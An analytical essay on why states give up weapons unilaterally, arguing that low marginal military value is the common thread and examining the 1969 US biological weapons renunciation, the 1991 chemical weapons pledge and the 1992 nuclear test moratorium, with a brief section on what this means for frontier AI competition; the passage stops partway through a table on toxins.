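# Low marginal military value as the common thread in unilateral weapons renunciations

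## The claim and the cases behind it

Unilateral renunciation is a state's decision to give up a weapon, or an activity such as testing one, without requiring rivals to do the same. States do this occasionally. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, when the Soviet Union also had them, and in 1992 Congress passed a law to end American nuclear test explosions. A state that gives up a weapon or activity alone gets no promise in return, so its decision needs explaining. One possible explanation, the low-value thesis, is that states renounce weapons alone mainly when those weapons add little to their security.

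Heather Williams directs the Project on Nuclear Issues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute. Williams (2026) writes in *Disarmament by Replacement* that states have repeatedly got rid of weapons they no longer needed but have "almost never disarmed weapons they still valued". Her subject is when and why states would give up nuclear weapons.

The sentence covers all disarmament, whether by treaty or unilateral, and that breadth leaves it open to challenge. Williams's monograph *On Theories of Change* (February 2026) lists among the milestones of disarmament the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union eliminated a whole class of ground-launched missiles. Both sides had thought those missiles worth deploying, and each gave up its own in exchange for the other doing the same. A state acting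 alone gets no such concession, so if the claim holds anywhere, it should hold for unilateral renunciation.

### Disarmament, obsolescence and replacement

Williams distinguishes disarmament from obsolescence, which people often conflate. She defines disarmament as an intentional process in which a government decides to rely less on a particular type of weapon and to hold fewer of them. A weapon is obsolete, regardless of what anyone decides about it, when it no longer has a meaningful strategic use, typically because something newer does the same job better.

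A weapon's loss of military value and a government's decision to renounce it do not always occur together. A government may go on storing a useless weapon for years, out of habit or because some branch of its forces depends on the budget. It could also, in principle, scrap a weapon that still does something nothing else can do, but Williams finds almost no historical cases of this. Instead, she finds that a successor arrives, the old weapon loses its value, and the government then disarms. The government still makes a real decision to disarm, but it gives up little military value by that point.

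She calls this sequence disarmament by replacement. The monograph specifies that a replacement must perform the same functions as the old weapon, which for nuclear weapons it lists as deterrence, prestige and military utility. Even if a new missile could destroy every target now assigned to a nuclear warhead, a government might still want the warhead for the prestige of being treated as a great power. Most of the historical examples are simpler, such as airplanes replacing zeppelins and tanks replacing horses. The October article adds crossbows, dreadnoughts (the big-gun battleships of the early twentieth century) and offensive biological weapons.

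Biological weapons differ from the other examples because a president publicly announced that his country would give them up. Nobody saw restraint in armies replacing their horses with tanks. Nor did anything new arrive in 1969 to take the place of biological weapons. If nuclear weapons were the replacement, they had already been available for more than two decades, so replacement alone does not explain the timing of the decision. Replacement is also only one way a weapon can come to have little value. The low-value thesis also covers weapons that never worked well.

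*Disarmament by Replacement*, an undated Belfer Center seminar abstract, gives Williams's summary of two explanations that compete with replacement. One is delegitimization, in which humanitarian concern, law or changing international norms lead states to give up a weapon. The other is that states disarm when political tensions ease. Williams instead calls a weapon's relative military utility "a decisive factor", which is much more cautious than "almost never" because it allows for other decisive factors.

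The explanations predict different behavior. If stigma drives renunciation, a state might give up a weapon it still finds useful, provided enough people come to abhor it, whereas if replacement drives it, a state might disarm in the middle of a bitter rivalry, provided it has something better. Williams treats the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons as a discouraging test of stigma, because more than 70 countries have joined but none of them has nuclear weapons or is allied with a state that does. This is only weak evidence, since the treaty has been in force only since 2021 and its supporters always expected norms to work slowly. Williams also credits delegitimization with the bans on land mines and cluster munitions, so the argument depends on whether the states that gave up those weapons still valued them.

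### What "valued" has to mean

Nuclear deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening a nuclear reply so destructive that no gain from the attack could be worth it. Retaliation in kind means answering an attack with the same type of weapon, gas for gas or germs for germs. American doctrine in the 1960s relied on retaliation in kind. *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* (Tucker and Mahan, 2009) describes the stockpile of lethal biological weapons as meant to deter a biological attack and, if deterrence failed, to let the president reply with the same. A state with nuclear weapons can threaten a devastating response to a biological attack without having biological weapons of its own, though an enemy might not believe the threat.

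The total value of a weapon is what it could do if the state had no other means of doing it. Its marginal value is what it adds to the state's security given everything else the state has, after rivals have responded. A spare front-door key opens the door exactly as well as the first key does, so its total value is the same. Someone with the first key already in a pocket loses very little by handing over the spare. (Not nothing, because people lose keys. A backup keeps some value as insurance, and the same goes for a backup weapon.)

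Rivals' responses can greatly reduce a weapon's value. If a new weapon gives its owner an edge for two years and then every rival builds one, the owner may end up no safer than before, or less safe, despite the money spent. A fair estimate therefore compares the state's security with and without the weapon after rivals have adjusted.

Williams's sentence has to be read as a claim about marginal value. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, Nixon (1969) announced the end of the biological program and described the consequences of germ warfare as "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable". A weapon with those consequences is not weak, so on the total reading the biological case would be a candidate exception to her rule. On the marginal reading it can be an example of the rule, if other parts of the American arsenal already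 served the same purposes. The evidence for that has to come from somewhere other than the decision itself, because inferring that a government did not value a weapon from the fact that it gave the weapon up makes the thesis true by definition.

### The main cases

The claim rests mainly on three American decisions. Nixon's announcement sets out the terms for biological weapons, Bush's *Statement on Chemical Weapons* (1991) those for chemical weapons, and a law of October 1992 those for nuclear tests. That law survives in the U.S. Code as *Testing of nuclear weapons* (2018).

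| Decision | What the United States gave up | What it kept | Conditional on others? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 25 November 1969 (extended to toxins in February 1970) | All lethal and incapacitating biological weapons | Research on defense, such as immunization; chemical weapons, under a pledge not to use them first; nuclear weapons | No |
| Chemical weapons, 13 May 1991 | Any use, even in retaliation; all stocks, within 10 years of the chemical weapons treaty's entry into force | The option of retaliating in kind until the treaty entered into force; nuclear weapons | In part: no named rival had to join, but the treaty had to take effect |
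| Nuclear test explosions, 2 October 1992 | Underground tests after 30 September 1996 | The nuclear arsenal; experiments that produce no nuclear yield; the ability to resume testing | In part: the ban lifted if any foreign state tested after that date |

Only the biological decision meets the definition of unilateral renunciation without qualification. Nixon said he hoped other nations would follow, and he backed a British draft treaty that until then only Canada had supported, but he did not make his decision conditional on either. He gave up a working arsenal. Tucker and Mahan list three incapacitating agents, two fungi for destroying crops, and lethal agents including anthrax and tularemia. A laboratory in Maryland, a test site in Utah and a factory in Arkansas supported the arsenal. In 1970 Nixon extended the renunciation to toxins, which are poisons that living organisms produce.

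In the same announcement, Nixon promised only that the United States would never be the first to use chemical weapons, which left the stocks and the option of retaliating in kind intact. Yet he called the use of chemical weapons, the class he kept, repugnant to the conscience of mankind. One administration, in a single review, gave up one class of weapon and kept another, so neither a general thaw in world politics nor a general disgust at poison and disease can explain the difference.

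Bush's statement is harder to classify. In it, the United States "unconditionally commits itself" to destroying its chemical stocks, but the ten-year period for doing so would begin only when the treaty entered into force. The promise not to retaliate with chemical weapons would also take effect only then. In May 1991 diplomats in Geneva were still negotiating the text, and the treaty did not enter into force until 1997. Bush made both promises unilaterally, without waiting for any particular rival, but neither would have taken effect if the negotiations had collapsed.

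The test ban had a different kind of condition, under which a later foreign test could end it. LCV's *Nuclear Testing Ban* summarizes the Senate amendment behind the law as halting US tests for nine months, then allowing up to 15 explosions to check the safety and reliability of existing weapons, then ending tests permanently unless the Commonwealth of Independent States, the grouping of former Soviet republics, tested again. Under the law as enacted, a test by any "foreign state" would lift the ban. The United States also did not move first, since the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had announced a halt to Soviet testing in October 1991, a year before the American law, according to The Reagan Vision's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Testing Moratorium*.

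The American halt became more unilateral than the law required. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025) dates the moratorium from 1992, so the United States never used the further tests the law allowed. India, Pakistan and North Korea have all tested since 1996. Under the law, those tests lifted the prohibition, but successive presidents kept the moratorium as policy. They also maintained the ability to resume testing within 24 to 36 months of a presidential order. President Trump suggested in October and November 2025 that the country might resume testing, and by September 2026 an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), described the major powers' voluntary moratorium as in question.

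The United States made all of these decisions within 23 years, and none of them involved giving up its nuclear weapons. Because the cases come from one country in one period, when it was among the strongest military powers, they are a narrow basis for a rule about states in general.

### Why the claim matters for AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building their successors. Several companies and at least two great powers compete in it, and each can argue that slowing down alone would only hand the lead to someone else. Past weapons renunciations are relevant to that argument because states gave up weapons that a rival could have continued to pursue.

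Williams instead treats AI as a possible source of whatever replaces nuclear weapons. Her October article lists advanced conventional weapons, synthetic biological agents and a capability that a "helpful" AI agent might develop as candidates to take over some nuclear functions. The monograph distinguishes slow from sudden replacement, and its strongest candidate for sudden replacement is a still undetermined product of generative AI. She warns that the replacements could be easier to use, less humane and further outside human control than nuclear weapons.

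Anyone who wants one country to slow frontier AI first can cite the American decisions as proof that a state is able to act alone, even in the middle of a rivalry with another nuclear power. An advocate can add that going first sometimes brings others along: Moniz (2022), in *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz on the 30th Anniversary*, a former US energy secretary, credits the 1992 law with prompting other countries to stop testing. (Gorbachev's earlier halt makes that credit doubtful for Moscow, though not for everyone.)

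Critics can accept every date in the table and still argue that the weapons given up added little military value. The United States had its nuclear deterrent before and after each decision, whereas a country that slowed frontier AI might be giving up an advantage that nothing else it owns could supply. If so, frontier AI is more like the airplane than like the weapons in the table, which were closer to zeppelins.

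## How to measure what a weapon adds

Testing the low-value thesis requires an estimate of a weapon's marginal value and something to compare it with. The estimate is a subtraction:

marginal value = the state's security with the weapon − its security without it

Both terms of the subtraction assume the same other forces and count rivals' reactions. A state that reasons this way compares the weapon's marginal value with the benefits of renouncing it, such as money saved, a better reputation, and less reason for other countries to acquire the weapon. It gives the weapon up when the benefits are larger. Each effect can count only once, so if a rival would scrap its own arsenal on seeing the state without one, that reaction belongs in the subtraction and not among the benefits.

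*Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro 2016) uses nearly the same comparison to explain why states acquire nuclear weapons. In its theory, a state is willing to build them only if it expects to gain more in security than the program costs, and the reactions of adversaries and allies help determine whether it succeeds. The comparison is somewhat different for renunciation, because a state that has a weapon has already paid to develop it. If a weapon adds 3 units of security but costs 10 units to build and 2 to maintain, a state without it would not build it, but a state that already had it would keep it if giving it up saved only the upkeep. The reasons some states never built a weapon are therefore only weak evidence of why others gave one up.

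### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a major attack would do 1,000 units of harm to a state, and that a biological arsenal makes such an attack slightly less likely by deterring attackers.

| State | Chance of attack without the arsenal | Chance with it | Marginal value of the arsenal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has nuclear weapons | 2.0% | 1.9% | 0.1% of 1,000 = 1 unit |
| Has no nuclear weapons | 10% | 6% | 4% of 1,000 = 40 units |

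The two biological arsenals are identical, but one is worth 40 times as much as the other. If renouncing its arsenal would bring either state 5 units of benefit, mostly in saved upkeep, the nuclear state would end up 4 units better off and the other state 35 units worse off. Debs and Monteiro describe the same pattern for nuclear weapons and conventional strength. The weaker a state is relative to its adversaries, the more a bomb would improve its security, and strong states try to get one only when they face the most severe threats.

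The result depends on how much damage an attack would do as well as how likely it is. If an attack would do 10,000 units of damage, the nuclear state's arsenal is worth 10 units and the state should keep it, even though the chance of attack falls by the same tenth of a percentage point. Nobody can measure so small a change in the chance of attack, so in practice officials have to argue instead about whether the weapon does anything their other forces cannot.

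Rivals' reactions, which the table already includes, can turn a gain into a loss. Suppose the nuclear state's arsenal prompts a rival to build one too, so the chance of attack is 2.2% instead of 1.9%. The arsenal is now worth minus 2 units, and the state should scrap it even if renouncing brings nothing else. Something similar happened on a small scale in World War I, when the enemy's reaction made it dangerous for German soldiers to carry a bayonet with a serrated edge, though it sawed wood as well as before. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) write in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* that Germany withdrew the bayonet unilaterally after reports that British and French troops would torture and kill any German they found with one.

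Under this decision rule, a state could give up a weapon worth 40 units because renouncing it brought 50. The low-value thesis adds the empirical claim that this seldom happens, and that most renunciations come from a small marginal value rather than a large benefit. Scharre and Lamberth's review of attempts to limit weapons from ancient times to the present gives this claim qualified support. They consider military value the most important influence on whether states want limits, and they find that most successful bans cover weapons that are not particularly effective. But they think it too simple to conclude that states never restrict a useful weapon, because states also weigh its usefulness against how horrible it seems and how an enemy might reply. Most of their cases are agreements, in which each side gets something in return for its restraint. A state acting alone will usually get less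 in return, so its choices should lean further toward weapons of low value.

The subtraction also counts only security, which is reasonable for most weapons. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which compares AI governance with earlier arms control, describes the value of nuclear weapons as purely military and the economic incentives to develop them as weak. It contrasts this with AI, which has both military and economic value. The same calculation for AI would therefore need an economic term.

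### Four routes to low value

A weapon can have low marginal value because another weapon already does its job, because it is unreliable, because the state can get the same benefit another way, or because it helps rivals more than its owner.

In the invented example, the weapon adds little because it is redundant, meaning that another weapon in the arsenal does the same job. This fits a finding by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, summarized by Scharre and Lamberth, that states resist banning a weapon when it is the only means of accomplishing certain goals. Britain's decision to stop pursuing biological weapons in 1957 and France's in 1967 may be real cases of redundancy. Poor Toulabi (2021), in *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*, attributes both decisions to a shift in priorities toward nuclear weapons, but a government might drop one program to pay for another without thinking that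 the two did the same job.

The statistical evidence for redundancy is weaker than it once seemed. In 2014 the political scientists Horowitz and Narang reported that having nuclear weapons reduced the chance that a state would start pursuing chemical or biological weapons almost to zero. Poor Toulabi traced this result to how the dataset was built. Every nuclear state in it already had chemical weapons when it got the bomb, and most had biological weapons too, so they could hardly start pursuing them afterward. When he reran the analysis for 1945 to 2000 with new data on chemical and biological programs, having nuclear weapons made no statistically significant difference to whether states pursued either.

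That test is about starting programs, not ending them, and it rests on few cases. A more direct problem for the redundancy argument is that many nuclear states kept their chemical and biological arsenals for years after they had the bomb. Poor Toulabi attributes this to the different tactical and strategic purposes the weapons served. A nuclear arsenal can make a biological one redundant for deterring a major attack, but it does not replace an agent meant to make enemy soldiers ill for a few days. A claim that a weapon is redundant therefore has to specify for what purpose.

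Unreliability lowers a weapon's total value as well as its marginal value, because an unreliable weapon would serve a state poorly even if the state had no others. *The Tragedy of Productivity* describes chemical and biological weapons as unreliable in this way, since they are hard to control and often less effective than conventional arms. Poor Toulabi adds that biological weapons deter badly because their effects are slow and unpredictable, and because a successful large-scale attack depends on secrecy, while a deterrent works only if the enemy knows about it.

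A weapon can also be useless because its effects can't be controlled. In *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, an essay collection by Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues, Emma Curran and Nir Eyal argue that germs enhanced to cause pandemics spread too uncontrollably to be useful for attack or deterrence. Such a germ would kill enormous numbers of people, including the attacker's own. The argument is persuasive about attack but less so about deterrence, since a desperate government might try to deter others by threatening a disaster it would share.

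A substitute is another way to get what the renounced weapon or activity provided. It need not be a weapon, and a state may have to build it before it can safely give anything up. The main example is computer simulation in place of nuclear test explosions. Sometimes the substitute is a milder version of the same thing. Scharre and Lamberth say the ban on permanently blinding lasers succeeded partly because armies may still use lasers that dazzle temporarily, which have much the same effect on the battlefield.

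Allies can be substitutes too. In Debs and Monteiro's theory, a state whose ally reliably protects all its security interests has no reason to want nuclear weapons. If the ally leaves, the weapon regains its value, so a renunciation that depends on a substitute can fail when the substitute is lost. Debs and Monteiro find that states have acquired nuclear weapons in only two kinds of circumstances, one of which is a serious threat combined with an ally the state does not trust.

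A weapon may also help rivals more than its owner. In the example, the biological arsenal is worth 1 unit to the nuclear state and 40 to the weaker one. If the two are enemies, some of the weaker state's gain comes at the stronger state's expense, because the weaker state becomes more dangerous to threaten. The stronger state therefore has a reason to discourage the weapon everywhere, even if that means giving up its own. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes how states pursue the same aim through treaties by seeking equal limits on technologies that are more useful to their adversaries.

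A state acting alone has no such treaty. If it gives up its arsenal, it certainly loses 1 unit, and it gains only if the weaker state also goes without the weapon. But the weaker state would want to keep a weapon worth 40 units. The strong state's restraint makes most sense where its own program spreads the weapon, for example by proving that it can work or by training people who later work elsewhere.

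### The charge of circularity

At least one of the four routes will seem to fit almost any weapon, which makes it easier to call a weapon low-value merely because a state gave it up. Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, made a similar objection to explanations of nuclear decisions. According to Poor Toulabi, the objection is that analysts see a government start or stop a program and then work backward to the threat that "must" have caused the decision.

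South Africa built six nuclear bombs in the 1980s and destroyed them in 1991. Sagan sets out the usual security explanation before challenging it: South Africa built the bombs against a Soviet-backed threat and no longer needed them once the threat had gone. To cover cases like this one, he notes, the explanation has to assume that threats can change radically or that governments can reevaluate them. But if analysts can appeal to reevaluation whenever the threat has not changed, the explanation fits every case. Another motive also fits the dates. Poor Toulabi finds that the outgoing apartheid government wanted to keep chemical and biological weapons from a future government led by the African National Congress, and adds that similar motives played a role in its nuclear decision. If so, the bombs might still have been useful to South Africa when the government destroyed them, partly to keep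 them from its successor.

The definition of marginal value also has a loophole, because it counts rivals' reactions. Debs and Monteiro point out that a state may drop a nuclear program because it fears that an enemy will bomb it. Suppose the weapon would be worth 40 units if nobody interfered, but the risk of a preventive attack subtracts 45. The marginal value is then minus 5, so a supporter of the thesis could count a state that gave in to a threat as another success. Analysts can avoid this by reporting the value both before and after rivals react. If the first figure is high and the second is low, the case is evidence about coercion, but only weak evidence about whether states give up useful weapons voluntarily.

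The best independent evidence of a weapon's value is probably a military assessment written before the decision, when the outcome was still unknown. Even these assessments can be biased, because their writers often favored a particular outcome. Sagan argues that weapons serve bureaucratic interests as well as national security, and an office that runs a weapons program has an incentive to describe it as essential. Assessments can also conflict, as when the Pentagon produced two contradictory papers on biological weapons in 1969. Leaders' later statements are even weaker evidence because, as Poor Toulabi notes, decision makers like to present their choices as serving the national interest.

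War plans are hard to write for show. If commanders have assigned a weapon targets, crews and aircraft, they probably expect to use it. But plans can stay secret for decades, and a weapon meant only for retaliation may deter attacks even if it has a small role in the plans.

Spending is easier to find but harder to interpret. It measures what a weapon costs, and a cheap weapon can be very valuable. Governments can also keep funding a weapon that no leader much wants. In the collection by Bertherat and colleagues, Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane warn that bureaucratic forces inside large government organizations can drive biological weapons development even when political leaders have not made it a goal. A falling budget is also poor evidence if officials began cutting because they already expected the program to end.

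Another check is what comparable states chose. If other countries with nuclear weapons and similar enemies also did without biological weapons, that suggests the weapons had low value. But it is often unclear who had them. The introduction to the same collection cites a study of the 44 countries that others have suspected of pursuing biological weapons since 1915. According to that study, 18 of them probably never had a program and three only considered one. States also influence each other's choices. Canada ended its work on biological weapons in 1969, and Poor Toulabi lists the surprise American renunciation that year among the reasons. Counting Canada as separate evidence of low value would therefore partly count the American decision twice.

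A weapon's use in later wars shows what it can do for a particular user against a particular enemy. Iraq used large amounts of gas to stop massed Iranian infantry attacks in the 1980s, which is some evidence of its value to an army on the defensive but much weaker evidence of its value to the United States. Lack of use is even harder to interpret. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, yet hardly anyone concludes that nuclear weapons are worthless to the states that have them.

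Because these measures fail in different ways, they are more convincing when they agree. A clear counterexample to the thesis would be a state that gave up a weapon alone and without being threatened, after assessments, plans and budgets from before the decision had all indicated that the weapon was important. If a state keeps a nearly worthless weapon for decades, that suggests governments are not making the comparison in the model, or that they see the weapon's value differently. It does not contradict the thesis, which is about the weapons that states renounce.

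### Actual and perceived value

Assessments, plans and budgets record what people thought a weapon was worth, which may be far from its actual worth. Sagan quotes John Deutch, who later directed the CIA, as saying that the basic motive for seeking nuclear weapons is "the perception that national security will be improved". Poor Toulabi similarly argues that threats affect weapons decisions only through leaders' perceptions, and suggests that this may be why measures of outside threat predict so little in statistical studies of weapons programs.

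Governments can badly misjudge a weapon's military value, especially when the weapon is new. At the Hague conference of 1899, they tried to restrict weapons dropped from balloons, expanding bullets and gas-filled projectiles. Scharre and Lamberth argue that the delegates were right to expect trouble from all three but wrong about how the technologies would develop. The delegates did not foresee how hard it would be to defend against air attack, and they did not ban gas released from canisters, a gap that Germany exploited in World War I. Scharre and Lamberth also note that states may be reluctant to give up a capability whose military value they do not yet know. This uncertainty can make a weapon seem more valuable, because giving it up means losing the chance that it will prove decisive.

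To test whether low value explains why states renounce weapons, researchers need to measure perceived value, meaning what decision-makers believed at the time. A president who wrongly thinks a weapon is useless will give it up as readily as one who is right. Actual value matters for judging whether the state was less safe afterward, so anyone who cites a past renunciation as proof that restraint is safe has to assess actual value too.

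Perceived value could also explain why the United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, more than two decades after the first nuclear weapons. The biological weapons may already have been redundant when a new president first asked what they were for. But the security explanation of South Africa's disarmament was so hard to refute because it also relied on officials having reevaluated their weapons. Such an explanation is credible only if documents from before the decision show officials changing their minds.

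## Biological weapons beside a nuclear arsenal

Many of the papers in which American officials debated biological weapons in 1969, before Nixon renounced them, are now public. They are the best available evidence against the charge of circularity.

### The review of 1969

Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird started the process on April 30, 1969, when he told Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that he was increasingly concerned about the country's chemical and biological programs, the policy behind them and their public image. Laird asked for a review by the National Security Council. Kissinger ordered it in *National Security Study Memorandum 59* (1969), or NSSM 59, which gave an interagency group until September 5 to report.

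Nixon later said that nobody had made such a review in over 15 years. In that time the American nuclear stockpile had grown from about 2,000 warheads to more than 25,000. If biological weapons became redundant during those years, no review had required officials to recognize it. This partly explains why the decision came in 1969. The papers show a new administration pressing a question that earlier ones had never settled, rather than many officials changing their minds.

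The Pentagon's contribution was late, and Kissinger moved the deadline to October 5, according to the list of records in the State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. The Pentagon then produced two papers with opposite conclusions about whether biological weapons were useful. By late October the Office of the Secretary of Defense was recommending defensive research only, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, wanted to keep a full capability.

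The National Security Council staff's summary of the evidence for Kissinger described biological agents as cheap and so potent that a small amount could infect hundreds of square miles. The staff still concluded that lethal biological weapons had "no clearly defined military utility", partly because retaliation would take too long. Since infected people fall ill only after days of incubation, the United States would need days to notice an attack and more time to deliver its own, and the enemy would take several more days to fall ill. Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, thought incubation might take two weeks and retaliation another two.

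The staff also thought the effects were hard to predict and confine, even within a large target area. The agents deteriorated in storage, so the Army had to replace part of its stock every year, including 16 tons of wheat rust, a fungus for destroying crops, at a cost of $800,000. The staff judged that lethal biological weapons would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear exchange.

These findings include two of the reasons a weapon can have low military value. Delay, decay and poor control would make biological weapons less useful to any owner, while redundancy depends on what other weapons the owner has. The American weapons had both problems, so this case cannot show that redundancy alone would have been enough.

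Biological incapacitating agents, meant to make people ill without killing most of them, were not redundant. The United States had no chemical incapacitant that worked well, so the biological agents were its only means of disabling an enemy force for several days. The staff still dismissed them because it saw an advantage only in striking first against an unprepared and undefended enemy that could not escalate, and thought that keeping the weapons for that purpose would do serious political damage.

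### The Joint Chiefs' case

Rear Admiral Frank Vannoy defended biological weapons for the Joint Chiefs on October 30, in a discussion recorded in the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969). Kissinger asked him why the United States would need them if it was already using nuclear weapons. Vannoy replied that it would depend on how much destruction was wanted, and gave Western Europe as an example. Presumably he meant that a disease would leave the cities standing. Kissinger then asked whether an epidemic in Western Europe might spread to Eastern Europe, and Vannoy said the population could be prepared.

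His better argument was that biological weapons might not stay redundant. If the superpowers agreed to strict limits on nuclear weapons, the United States could face a strong Soviet biological arsenal with nothing to match it. On this view, biological weapons were a backup whose value would rise if the nuclear arsenal shrank.

Vannoy gave the example of using incapacitants on an island that American forces wanted to capture. One agent would give the defenders a high fever within two to four days, lasting a week to ten days. He accepted that some children, old people and sick people would die. Vincent McRae, from the White House science office, answered that there was little data on how well such an attack would work, even on an island.

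The full National Security Council met on November 18. In the minutes, reprinted in *U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni, 2014), General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, presents the weapons as cheap insurance. Agents and delivery systems cost $7 million a year, less than one ten-thousandth of the defense budget. The factory at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could start production within 30 days, but reopening it after a closure would take two to three years. Wheeler thought that being unable to respond to an attack would be a catastrophe, and pointed out that the United States had great difficulty finding out what its enemies possessed.

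That argument is stronger than it first appears. Wheeler said the stockpile amounted to pounds, not tons, and Vannoy had already conceded that the country had no militarily significant quantity of lethal agents. The Joint Chiefs were really defending the ability to make a large arsenal quickly, which can be worth a small expense as insurance even when nobody can describe a likely occasion for using it.

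Nobody else at the meeting wanted to keep the weapons as insurance. DuBridge doubted that they had much value for retaliation and thought it would be better to respond with chemical weapons than with nuclear ones, which gave the United States a second substitute. Laird, whose department owned the biological weapons, said they had no deterrent quality. Before Laird spoke, even Wheeler had conceded that the Joint Chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones, and said they would like to see a minimal research program directed at defense. His remark may be the most useful in the record for the thesis, because the Joint Chiefs had the most reason to exaggerate the weapons' importance.

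A week later, on November 25, Nixon announced the renunciation. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) turned it into instructions for the agencies. The memorandum limited the biological program to defensive research but let scientists study offensive techniques where they needed to know what to defend against, so the United States kept some of the knowledge it would need to restart the offensive program. However, the country lost Pine Bluff's 30-day readiness. In 1971 the health department took over the biological plant there and used it for research on poisons.

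The administration accepted this loss while knowing very little about the Soviet program. Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, planned to tell the council that its knowledge of Soviet capabilities and intentions was very limited, and Vannoy had said that without inspections on the ground the United States could not tell whether a country was producing biological weapons. If the administration had thought its biological arsenal was deterring the Soviet Union from using one, it would probably have wanted better information before scrapping the weapons.

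### What the field trials had shown

The weapons may still have been able to kill or sicken people. The Issues in Science and Technology review *Biological warfare*, which discusses Ed Regis's history of the program, describes Nixon as ending it just when 25 years of effort had finally succeeded.

Much of that effort went into open-air trials. In September 1950 a Navy ship off San Francisco sprayed bacteria that scientists then believed were harmless, and the Army calculated that almost all of the city's 800,000 residents had inhaled them. Such trials measured how far a cloud would travel, but they could not show how many people a real agent would make ill. In 1965 the military therefore sprayed the live bacteria that cause tularemia and Q fever over the Pacific near Johnston Atoll, upwind of boats carrying caged monkeys.

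In 1968, a jet fighter near Eniwetok Atoll released staphylococcal enterotoxin B, a bacterial poison that causes fever, vomiting and weakness. The military calculated from the results that a single weapon could cover 2,400 square kilometers, about three times the land area of New York City, and cause casualties among 30 percent of the unprotected people there. Most victims would recover, but a lethal agent that spread equally well could kill on the scale of a nuclear weapon.

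Officials in the review did not dispute this. When Kissinger asked whether biological weapons were easier to produce than some alternatives, Vannoy said they were and added that they would be highly effective against a civilian population. Henry Loomis of the US Information Agency, which handled the government's publicity abroad, said American experiments indicated that the weapons would be extremely effective in any air-conditioned building. McRae's complaint about missing data concerned only how badly the illness would impair soldiers defending a position.

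The weapons therefore had high total value, at least for killing civilians, but low marginal value, because the United States could already destroy any city within an hour. In January 1970 Kissinger recalled that the review had found nuclear weapons preferable for strategic attack, and that the Joint Chiefs had endorsed this. The trials also weaken the charge that the weapons never worked, but only for a planned attack on an unprotected population in suitable weather. The main objection to using the weapons in retaliation was the incubation period, which the trials did not change.

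### Other reasons to give them up

Low military value explains why a government would lose little by renouncing a weapon, but the government also needs a reason to do so. Saving $7 million a year was hardly enough to justify a presidential announcement, and officials discussed several other benefits.

Public hostility was one reason Nixon renounced biological weapons. In 1968 thousands of sheep died in Utah after a nerve agent test, and in July 1969 a nerve agent leak on Okinawa hospitalized about two dozen Americans. Other governments were also criticizing the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. On the eve of the November meeting, Laird told Kissinger that nobody could support biological warfare. At the meeting, Nixon asked for a positive public statement presenting the decision as an example of the right leadership.

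But these incidents all involved chemicals, and Nixon kept the chemical arsenal. If public anger had determined which weapons to give up, that arsenal should have gone first. Hostility to both chemical and biological weapons created pressure to act, but judgments about military value seem to have determined which weapons he gave up.

Laird openly wanted to protect the chemical arsenal, which he considered necessary for deterrence. He told the council that it was falling into a trap by treating chemical and biological weapons together, because people who opposed biological warfare also opposed chemical warfare. The decision memorandum accordingly abolished the term "chemical and biological warfare". In December Laird complained that agencies were still using it. Mauroni thinks the separation failed because Congress and others kept treating the two together, which made it harder to modernize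 the chemical weapons.

This motive fits the low-value thesis but adds a military benefit to renunciation, because the administration was giving up a weapon it thought weak for the sake of one it thought stronger. The motive also gave Laird a reason to talk down biological weapons, so his statement that they had no deterrent quality is weaker evidence than Wheeler's reluctant retreat.

The United States also renounced biological weapons to discourage other countries from acquiring a "poor man's atomic bomb". The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who knew Kissinger and lobbied him, argued that the United States had no interest in pioneering a cheap weapon of mass destruction that weaker countries could copy. At the October meeting, Kissinger asked whether countries could acquire biological weapons before nuclear ones, and everyone agreed that they could. He also said that attention from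 senior officials tends to raise a program's priority, and called the low interest in biological weapons a form of tacit arms control.

The risk of teaching others is the fourth route to low value, in which a weapon helps rivals more than its owner. It was probably a real consideration, but it takes up very little of the recorded discussion and came up far less often than delay, redundancy and political drawbacks. The agencies' main arguments against keeping lethal agents were instead uncertain control, the lack of any need for the weapons as a deterrent, and the limits that keeping them would place on American arms control policy.

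### Toxins

The November decision left out toxins. They do not reproduce or spread from person to person, which makes them chemicals, but in 1969 the United States could make those of military interest only by growing bacteria or extracting them from other organisms. On December 31, the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 85* ordered a separate review. Michael Guhin, who worked on the subject for Kissinger, had advised him that the decision should depend on how useful toxins were as chemical weapons and whether stockpiling them contributed to national security, which are the criteria we would expect if governments renounce weapons because they have little military value.

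The United States held less than 15 pounds of lethal toxins and 100 pounds of incapacitating ones, all for research, and had no plant for producing them in quantity. McRae considered botulinum toxin a poor weapon because an enemy could immunize its troops, which would multiply the necessary dose by 100,000. Shellfish poison was more dangerous and had no effective vaccine, but nobody knew how to mass-produce it. Masks gave reasonably good protection against both. Toxins would therefore work best in a surprise attack, but the United States had just promised not to use chemical weapons first. For retaliation, McRae preferred VX, a nerve agent already in the arsenal.

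Vannoy replied that the military had paid toxins very little attention and that they might prove to be the best thing it had. A toxin could cover a much larger area than the same amount of an ordinary chemical agent, and staphylococcal enterotoxin, the poison from the 1968 trial, was the most promising candidate for a working incapacitant. The officials narrowed the choice to three options.

| Option | Toxins the United States could make for weapons | Who favored it |
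|---|---|---|
| I | Any toxin | Admiral Thomas Moorer of the Joint Chiefs |
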